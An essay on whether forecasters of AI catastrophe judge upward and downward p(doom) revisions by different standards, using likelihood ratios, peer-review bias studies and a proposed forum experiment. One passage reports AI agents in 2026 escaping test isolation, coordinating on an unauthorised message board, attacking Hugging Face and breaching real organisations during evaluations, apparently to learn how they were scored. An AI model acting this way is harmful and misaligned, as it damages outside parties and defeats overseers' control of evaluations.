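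The dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April under the motto "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. One commenter on the update called the numbers reasonable and placed his own dates between the two men's. After more thought, he revised his dates slightly later, so at least one reader didn't simply follow them. The group's next update, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made its dates slightly earlier still.

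The largest change came in November 2026, when Lifland moved his median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thought the change was in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. He also thought that many of the people changing their minds should have done so months earlier.

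If Mowshowitz's second complaint is right, it explains why the last three updates all went in the same direction. People who had been slow to accept evidence of acceleration would have to keep revising their estimates to catch up, and an attentive observer could have predicted this. The same pattern could occur even if nobody discounted reassuring evidence.

Between 2025 and 2026, the median dates for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also moved later. Insiders have also criticised forecasts for being too early. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. Its author, who works at an AI safety organisation, thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion.

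Prominent forecasters in this community have publicly revised their estimates in both directions within a couple of years, which is hard to reconcile with a strong, general bias towards alarm. A milder form of the accusation could still be true, since a forecaster could be fair about dates and still dismiss evidence that alignment was going well. These forecasters are also famous, and publishing forecasts is their job, so Kokotajlo can probably push a date back by three years more easily than Ana can lower her p(doom).

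### If estimates rose, was there a good reason?

If better surveys did show that insiders' p(doom) had risen, a defender could answer that new evidence justified the increase. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. If the experts' forecasts were too slow, we would expect them to revise towards faster progress, and anyone who thinks faster progress makes AI more dangerous to raise their p(doom) as a result.

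Events in 2026 provided more direct evidence about the danger. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Sceptics had often asked for evidence of this kind, involving real systems that belonged to other people.

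How far such an incident should move someone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. As a guess, the probability that agents would break out of a test by 2026 might be 90% if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and 60% if it isn't, since careless testing could produce a break-in either way. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, which would move Ana from 15% to about 21% and Ben from 40% to 50%. Both should raise their estimates, so a colleague who thanked only Ben would again be judging them by how high their estimates are.

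People can reasonably disagree about that ratio. METR thought the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, which is far from both trying to seize power and doing as they were told. A reader who raised their estimate from 15% to 70% because of this incident alone would need a ratio of about 13, and would have to explain why the incident was so much less likely in a world that avoids catastrophe than in one that doesn't.

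The drift and learning explanations therefore make different predictions about the months after July 2026. If people were learning, informed outsiders should have raised their estimates too, though perhaps by less if they thought a break-in was compatible with safe development. If only insiders raised theirs, it would be unclear which group had misread the incident. Surveying both groups before and after the incident would help settle the question, but the surveys above didn't do this.

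The specialists' forecasts of AI progress were better, but that leaves most of the disagreement about catastrophe unresolved. A sceptic might give very powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving and catastrophe a 1% chance if it does, for a p(doom) of 0.5%. A worried specialist might put the two figures at 90% and 20%, for a p(doom) of 18%. If the tournament's results persuaded the sceptic that the specialist was right about progress, the sceptic would raise the first figure to 90%, but the resulting p(doom) of 0.9% would still be twenty times lower than the specialist's. Test scores in mathematics have little bearing on the second figure, which depends on whether people can align such systems, control them or agree not to build them.

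When the Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, it found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter were about as worried as the rest. That may be partly because the 38 questions ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen doesn't necessarily carry over to AI. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he has, the specialists will have been closer on a much more important question than the result of a mathematics test, but a sceptic could accept that and still put the risk from AI at 1%.

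## A fair test for revisions in either direction

Ana's colleague has to examine Ana's revision itself to decide whether Ana was right to lower her estimate, because she can't judge that from surveys of a whole field. She then has to examine Ben's revision in the same way. She can give both revisions the equal care Bensinger asked for and still accept one and reject the other.

Suppose a research group announces 50 downward revisions and 50 upward ones. Twenty of the downward revisions and ten of the upward ones rest on bad evidence. A checker who never made a mistake would reject 40% of the downward revisions and 20% of the upward ones. Someone who saw only those percentages might accuse her of bias against good news, even though she applied the same standard to both. If she tried to look even-handed by rejecting 15 of each, she would have to accept five badly supported downward revisions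 and reject five sound upward ones.

The numbers could just as easily be reversed. Either way, a difference in rejection rates is not evidence of a double standard unless somebody has independently found out how many revisions of each kind deserved rejection.

### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they became so silly. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, he tells critics to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". He compares the task to checking a sum, which a critic can do only by working through it. The thinker's wishes may help to explain a mistake once the critic has found it, but the critic can't tell from them whether there is one.

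A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a later part of the essay, where Lewis grants that all beliefs have causes and treats a reason as a special kind of cause. Bulverists try to show that their opponents' beliefs have only causes and their own have only reasons. Ana may well have felt relieved when she read her experiments, and the relief may have helped change her mind, but the experiments could still be a good reason for changing it.

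Lewis's advice assumes the critic can do the sum. If Ana relies on published experiments, her colleague can do it by reading the methods and data. She can't if Ana cites reassuring results from a former employer that she isn't allowed to describe, or a feeling, after ten years in the field, that the remaining problems are manageable. The colleague must then decide how far to trust Ana, so Ana's motives become relevant. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon recommends an operation may reasonably ask whether the surgeon earns a fee for each one, while another surgeon who can read the scan has much less need to ask.

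### How results affect judgments of method

Doing the sum fairly is hard, because people judge a method partly by whether they like its result. The psychologist Mahoney (1977) tested this in *Publication Prejudices* by sending a short manuscript to 75 people who had reviewed papers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. It described an invented experiment on whether children who receive prizes for solving puzzles lose interest in puzzles when the prizes stop. Behaviourists strongly denied that they would. All the reviewers read the same introduction and method. Some then saw results that supported the behaviourist view, while others saw the same graph with the labels on two of its curves swapped, so that the results contradicted it.

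Mahoney received 67 reviews, spread over these and three other versions. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers who saw the welcome results gave the method an average of 4.2, and those who saw the unwelcome results gave the identical method 2.4. One reviewer in the first group called the paper "a very fine study", while one in the second said it had so many problems that it was difficult to know where to begin.

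The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It gave the number of children as eight, but the procedure required three equal groups. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers with welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 with unwelcome ones. So Ana's colleague may have found a real fault in Ana's experiments and still have missed the same fault in Ben's.

Mahoney's groups were small, and the confidence interval for the difference in method scores runs from about 0.3 to 3.8 points. He also inferred the reviewers' opinions from the journal they worked for. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a notice for science editors, summarises a larger trial by Emerson and colleagues, who gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference.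 Reviewers gave the positive version higher marks for its methods and found more errors in the other. Discover Magazine's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later study that found a similar preference, though not a huge one, and notes that earlier experiments of this kind had generally found larger effects.

All three studies suggest that people who know the result may find it hard to judge the method separately. They don't show that AI safety researchers favour alarming results. Mahoney's reviewers seem to have protected a theory, and the orthopaedic reviewers preferred a positive finding to a null one. In AI safety, "the training held" and "the attack worked" could both count as positive findings.

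Mahoney therefore proposed asking reviewers to assess a study's relevance and method before they saw its results. But reviewers agreed much less about the quality of the method than they expected. They predicted an agreement score of 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the actual score was 0.03. One person's opinion of Ana's experiments is thus an unreliable basis for judging them, and it would be better to ask several people.

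### Imagining the opposite result

Ana's colleague already knows how both series came out, so she can't judge them blind. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984) tested a possible substitute in *Considering the Opposite*. In two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of somebody's personality, they led some participants to think about the opposite possibility and told others to be as fair and unbiased as they could. Thinking about the opposite reduced bias more.

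*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024), a review of methods for reducing bias, describes a prompt of this kind. The prompt asked people whether they would have had the same opinion of a study's quality if the study had reached the opposite conclusion. This is more useful than telling people to be fair, because most people think they already are. A colleague who asks herself this about Ana's experiments may realise that she objected to the sample size only after she saw the result.

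The technique has limits. Axt and To mention that people who consider the opposite may split the difference between two possibilities, or become less certain and settle for a middling answer. The exercise would then make the colleague more moderate without making her more accurate, and she would underreact to strong evidence. Axt and To also describe an experiment in which considering an alternative helped only if people found it believable. The benefit can also vary from one judgment to another. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people rated a company's suppliers after seeing a misleadingly high starting figure. Considering the opposite lowered some of their ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on others.

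### The test, step by step

These findings suggest an order for checking a revision:

1. State the evidence without the conclusion. Describe what the researchers did, to how many models and under what conditions, and leave out which way the estimate moved.
2. Judge its strength, expressed as a likelihood ratio.
3. Ask whether evidence of the same quality would be enough for an equal move in the other direction, measured in log odds.
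4. List the person's actual motives for wanting a higher estimate and for wanting a lower one.
5. Discount only the part of the case that rests on trust.

Motives come fourth because a checker who began with them would probably judge the evidence differently, much as Mahoney's reviewers judged the method differently once they knew the results. The list should contain facts about the person, such as a job or a public promise, not motives the checker has guessed from the direction of the revision. It should also cover both sides. *Comparative bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at the entries under A in Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases and finds some that would make a LessWrong member overrate existential risk and others that would make the same member underrate it. Counting the entries on each side would prove nothing because, as a commenter there says, many reasonable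 claims have an almost endless list of biases pushing each way. The commenter also calls it a "cheesy tactic" to list only the biases that make people neglect one's own cause.

### Testing Ana and Ben

In this invented example, Ana read about 12 AI models trained to refuse dangerous requests. An independent team of experienced attackers decided in advance what would count as a failure, then spent two weeks on each model trying to defeat the training. The training held in 10 of the 12 models. Ben read about 12 other models that the same team attacked in the same way, and the training failed in 10 of them.

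The colleague first describes each series on a card: 12 models, two weeks each, independent attackers, criterion fixed in advance. The cards are identical, so if she prefers one series, its method can't be the reason.

She then estimates how strong the results are as evidence. She guesses that the training had a 60% chance of holding in at least ten of the 12 models if no catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if one is. Ana's result is therefore three times as probable if no catastrophe is coming. The colleague guesses the reverse for Ben's result, which gives a ratio of three in favour of catastrophe. On this evidence, Ana should have gone from 40% to about 18% and Ben from 15% to about 35%. Both went slightly too far, since moving between 15% and 40% requires a ratio of about 3.8.

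Someone who thinks that attacks on present models reveal little about future ones might put the ratio at 1.5. In that case, Ana should have stopped at about 31% and Ben at about 21%, so both overreacted badly. The colleague may defend either ratio, but she can't use 3 for Ben and 1.5 for Ana without identifying a difference between the experiments.

For the third step, she imagines that Ana's series had come out the other way and led Ana to raise her estimate from 15% to 40%. Ben raised his estimate this way, and she thanked him for it. She must either accept that Ana's actual revision is about as well supported as Ben's or withdraw her praise of his.

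The colleague considers motives only now. Ana has an offer from an AI company, and she might enjoy the work more if she thought the danger was small. She has also defended 40% in public talks, and a charity concerned with catastrophe pays her salary. Ben's closest friends all have high estimates, but he also has two young children and dearly wants to believe they will be safe. Each of them has reasons to want a higher number and reasons to want a lower one, and the colleague has no way to work out their net effect.

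The colleague doesn't need to add them up for the published experiments, which require very little trust. She asks Ana and Ben what explains the gap between 3 and 3.8. Ana mentions conversations with engineers that she promised not to repeat. Ben says something about the way the training failed gave him a bad feeling he can't put into words. In both cases the unshared part has a claimed ratio of about 1.26, since 3 × 1.26 is about 3.8. The colleague can give that part full weight, some weight or none.

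| Weight given to the unshared part | Ana, starting at 40% | Ben, starting at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 35% |
| Half | 17% | 37% |
| Full | 15% | 40% |

When the colleague first asked Ana what she was avoiding, the question was about something that could change the answer by at most three percentage points. If the colleague knew how often people with offers like Ana's give reassurance regardless of the facts, she could use the earlier calculation for mixed reporters to choose the weight. Giving Ana and Ben each other's reading would produce a far larger correction, because the two series cancel out.

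### When the verdicts should differ

Suppose instead that the attackers in Ana's series were beginners who spent two hours on each model, while Ben's evidence was unchanged. The colleague's cards would no longer match. Training that beginners can't defeat in two hours might still be weak, so she guesses that it would hold in at least ten models 90% of the time if no catastrophe is coming and 75% of the time if one is. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, which would take Ana from 40% to about 36%.

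The colleague should now tell Ana that her evidence is far too weak to support 15%, and tell Ben that his largely supports his revision. The colleague reaches different verdicts because the two experiments differ. She would have told Ana the same thing if Ana had been miserable about the result or had no job offer.

When the colleague imagines the beginners' attacks succeeding in the third step, she may notice that she would have taken that result much more seriously. This isn't bias, because a weak attack is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. By her own figures, the training would hold in fewer than ten models 10% of the time if no catastrophe is coming and 25% of the time if one is, a ratio of 2.5 in favour of catastrophe. Attackers powerful enough to defeat almost any training would be expected to succeed, so their failure would be more informative, and very good news.

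The question is whether she would accept equally strong evidence for an equal move in the other direction. That evidence isn't always the same experiment with its result reversed. Robbennolt (2002), a legal scholar and psychologist, gives judges and legislators related advice in *Evaluating Empirical Research Methods*. She warns them not to reject a study merely because its method involved a compromise, since every study's does. She says they should ask how much a different method would have changed the results, and in which direction. In Ana's series, better attackers would probably have defeated the training more often, so the objection matters.

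Robbennolt also cites research that, like Kunda's review, found that people have a harder time dismissing unwelcome evidence when it is strong. If the same is true of p(doom) estimates, prejudice will distort them most when the evidence is middling, as it usually is in this field.

### Knowledge of bias as ammunition

The colleague could learn all five steps and apply them only to people who lower their estimates. Yudkowsky warned about such misuse in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007). He recalls telling his mother that experts who claim to be 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. When he added that she should apply this to herself too, she replied that it was great and that she would use it all the time.

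Another acquaintance learned from Yudkowsky that clever people can be especially good at arguing away evidence they dislike. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without identifying a flaw in what he said. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reply a "Fully General Counterargument", the same objection one reader made to Valentine's post. He cites a study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge that found people who knew more about politics were more prone to several such biases, because they had more material for arguing against unwelcome facts.

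"You're coping" is the same kind of reply. Ana can't answer it with better experiments, because her colleague can explain those away too. A commenter in *Seq Rerun: Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, observed that accusing an opponent of a bias would probably weaken the opponent's position with onlookers even if the accusation were false. The commenter struggled to think of a way to misuse mathematics like this. That is a good argument for using explicit numbers in the second step, although someone determined to reach a conclusion can also choose convenient probabilities.

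Teaching people about bias isn't always harmful. *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024) reports that warning people about belief perseverance, the tendency to hold on to a belief after learning that the information behind it was false, works better than an older technique. But the warning concerns people's own beliefs, whereas Yudkowsky was mainly worried about how people use such knowledge in an argument.

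A simple record would help the colleague notice if she is applying the test unequally. Each time she questions a revision, she could note its direction, which steps of the test she carried out, and whether she mentioned a motive before looking at the evidence. If after a year she has examined nine lowered estimates and one raised one, though her team announced similar numbers of each, she has not applied the test equally, however careful she was each time. She should also apply the test to her own estimate, preferably using likelihood ratios chosen by someone who disagrees with her.

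### An experiment on a forum

Researchers could find out whether a whole community uses a double standard by showing its members invented posts. In one version, an author explains that a series of attacks on safety training failed and that their p(doom) has therefore fallen from 40% to 15%. In the other, the attacks succeeded and the author's p(doom) has risen from 15% to 40%. The posts would match in length, tone, experimental method and details about the author. Each member would read one post, assigned at random, and rate the quality of the argument and how far the author's wishes had influenced the conclusion. Nobody should read both posts, since comparing them would reveal the purpose of the test.

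The number of readers required depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations,

readers per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 readers per version, or 350 in total. That seems feasible on LessWrong, whose 2023 survey had 558 respondents, though it would need a large share of the people who answer surveys there. A difference of 0.2 would take about 390 per version. By the same formula, Mahoney's two main groups of 12 and 14 reviewers gave him an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 1.1 standard deviations.

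The researchers could also put the same arithmetical error into both posts, as happened by accident in Mahoney's study. Readers can easily adjust their ratings for the sake of appearances, but they can't report an error they haven't noticed. With 175 readers per version, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in the share who caught it, such as 40% against 55%.

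Readers might show a bias in one rating but not the other. They might think both arguments equally good but suspect the author of wishful thinking more often when the estimate falls. That would show unequal suspicion, but not that it affects how the group weighs evidence. Or they might rate the reassuring post lower for quality without suspecting its author of anything, in which case the group's estimates could be drifting upwards. The researchers could measure this drift more directly by asking readers for their own p(doom) before and after reading. If the evidence in the two posts was equally strong, but the alarming post raised readers' log odds by 0.4 on average and the reassuring one lowered them by 0.3, the group would be giving reassuring evidence about three-quarters of the weight it gave alarming evidence.

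The two versions described so far can't show whether readers distrust the first author for ending up at 15% or for having come down from 40%. Two more posts would help separate these explanations. Their authors would present the same experiments but say that they had been at 15% or 40% for years and that the results confirmed their view. If readers are equally suspicious of both authors at 15%, they are suspicious of optimists in general. With 175 readers for each of the four posts, the study would need 700 people.

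Deceiving forum members might annoy them. Mahoney told his reviewers about the experiment afterwards, and 13 of the 57 who answered his follow-up questions reacted negatively, mostly because of the deception. The researchers could announce beforehand that the posts are invented, but readers might then behave better than they would with real posts. They might also judge a stranger in a study more kindly than a rival they have argued with for years, or more harshly than a friend.

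The main weakness of the design is that reversing a conclusion may change how plausible it is. Suppose readers have good grounds from earlier work to believe that safety training fails in 80% of sound experiments. Suppose also that a fifth of all experiments are badly run and produce each result half the time. Then 16% of all experiments are sound ones in which the training held, and 10% are badly run ones with the same reported result. A reader of the reassuring post should therefore put the chance that the experiment was badly run at 10/26, or about 38%. For the alarming post, the chance is 10/74, or about 14%. A fair reader would rate the reassuring experiment lower, and the researchers would mistake this for prejudice.

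A surprising result is mainly a reason to suspect a mistake, so it is a weaker justification for suspecting the author's motives. But readers who suspect a mistake may look for its cause, so their motive ratings could also rise.

The researchers could reduce the problem by first showing the method alone to a separate group of members and asking how likely each result was. They would then use only an experiment whose two possible results seemed about equally likely and equally informative. They could also give the same posts to outsiders who know the technical literature but don't belong to the community. If both groups thought the two results equally likely but only the community marked down the reassuring post, plausibility would be a poor explanation. However, members' expectations might themselves come from years of discounting good news, and this design would miss that part of the bias.
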